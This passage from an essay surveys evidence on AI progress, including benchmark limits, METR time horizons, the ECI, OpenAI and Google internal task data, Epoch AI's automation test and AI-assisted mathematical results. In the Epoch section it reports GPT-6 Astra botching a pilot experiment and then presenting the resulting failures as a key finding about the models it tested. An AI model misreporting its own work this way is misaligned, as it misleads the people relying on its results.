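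The evidence for the earlier acceleration, in which the index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, is stronger but not conclusive. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data that contained no accelerations, and it falsely reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. METR's time horizon also began to grow faster at around the same time as the index, which makes a false alarm less likely.

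### Why benchmarks can overstate progress

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay up to millions of dollars for practice data that looks almost identical to the questions. A rise in score from 5 to 90 per cent in a year may therefore show that developers can solve a kind of problem once they concentrate on it. The essay adds that each further kind of problem costs more to solve. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI overestimates some models because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks.

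Another weakness of METR's tasks is that they are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the time horizon tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a model that can't do tidy tasks is unlikely to manage untidy ones. But models could well succeed at tidy tasks years before they can do untidy ones.

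Now that the best models pass most of METR's tasks, the results also depend more on how analysts process the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but changed those of older models less. An error like this can alter the slope of the trend as well as its level.

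METR has also tried a measure in dollars, which has no fixed maximum. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that an agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and human workers achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, people are cheaper. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent reduction cost them about $2,500 in labour.

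Each AI model could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The later models clearly did better, but the test predates GPT-6 and the human costs are very uncertain, so it can't yet show how fast this ability is growing.

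### Research tasks inside AI companies

The most direct challenge to the benchmarks comes from data on AI companies' own work. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares forecasts with the success rates that OpenAI and Google published for tasks inside their companies. The length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, and the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

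METR's way of timing tasks could explain much of this gap. METR times generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows a project may work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. But a constant gap wouldn't show that progress is slowing. If task lengths double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months.

Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks imply. The choice of success rate matters a great deal. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled it on tasks of four to eight hours. We can roughly estimate both thresholds by fitting METR's formula to the four success rates behind these gains, treating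 all tasks in each group as if they had the group's middle length.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The length of tasks that agents completed with 50 per cent success doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, but the length at 80 per cent success barely grew. The agents became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones, which supports Marcus's complaint that a 50 per cent threshold hides poor reliability. The 80 per cent result is weaker, because it extends the fit to tasks far shorter than those used to make it. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would make progress look slower than it was.

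### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's researchers tested whether AI could do the jobs of the organisation's staff by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee, with 100 per cent meaning that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

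In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra did not let the models it was testing write enough text, so 22 per cent of runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart even though it had examples of Epoch AI's house style.

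The test leaned towards tasks that AI can't yet do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Partial progress can also have no visible effect on the economy for a long time. Whether a model meets 65 or 90 per cent of the criteria, someone still has to find and fix its mistakes, and the large saving comes only when that work is no longer needed.

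In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores. A model can evidently set a record on the index without doing office work reliably. The two rounds were only a month apart, which is too short a time to show whether such work is improving slowly or quickly.

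### Discoveries in mathematics and science

Results outside benchmarks suggest the opposite, at least in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it the next day. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December post by djbinder on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

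Practice on similar questions can't explain these results, since nobody knew the answers. The results also count against the prediction in the Interconnects essay that AI would not cause "seismic shifts" in any field within a few years. But mathematics is the field where a computer can most easily check an answer, so the results are weaker evidence about work that is hard to grade. The list of famous problems is also finite, so this count too will flatten if AI solves most of them.

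Examples from other fields are harder to weigh. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that the same model coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days to write an operating system that starts up on a laptop. Both would have been far beyond the models of 2024. But Anthropic chose to publicise the operating system, and one success doesn't show how often such projects fail.

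### Slowing, steady and accelerating measures

| Measure | Recent pattern | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Older percentage benchmarks | Slowing | They are close to their maximum |
| Reliable (80%) success on OpenAI's research tasks | Slow growth | Few months of data, changing tasks |
| ECI | Steady since September 2024, after an acceleration | Developers train for benchmarks |
| 50% success on OpenAI's research tasks | Fast growth | Rough estimate from four figures |
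| METR's time horizon | Accelerating | Few tasks are hard enough for the best models |
| Famous mathematical problems solved | Accelerating sharply | Computers can check the answers |

The ECI deserves the most weight as a measure of general progress because it covers the widest range of tests. Scores on Anthropic's internal version have also risen faster since October 2025. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon suggests that growing inputs have stopped producing more capable models, so the fourth premise is well supported for work with checkable answers. For open-ended work that has to be reliable, there is too little data to tell steady improvement from a plateau.

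The link between inputs and capability also means that capability will grow more slowly if inputs do. If compute growth fell from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms and data kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise about three quarters as fast as before, based on the central estimates of Ho and colleagues.
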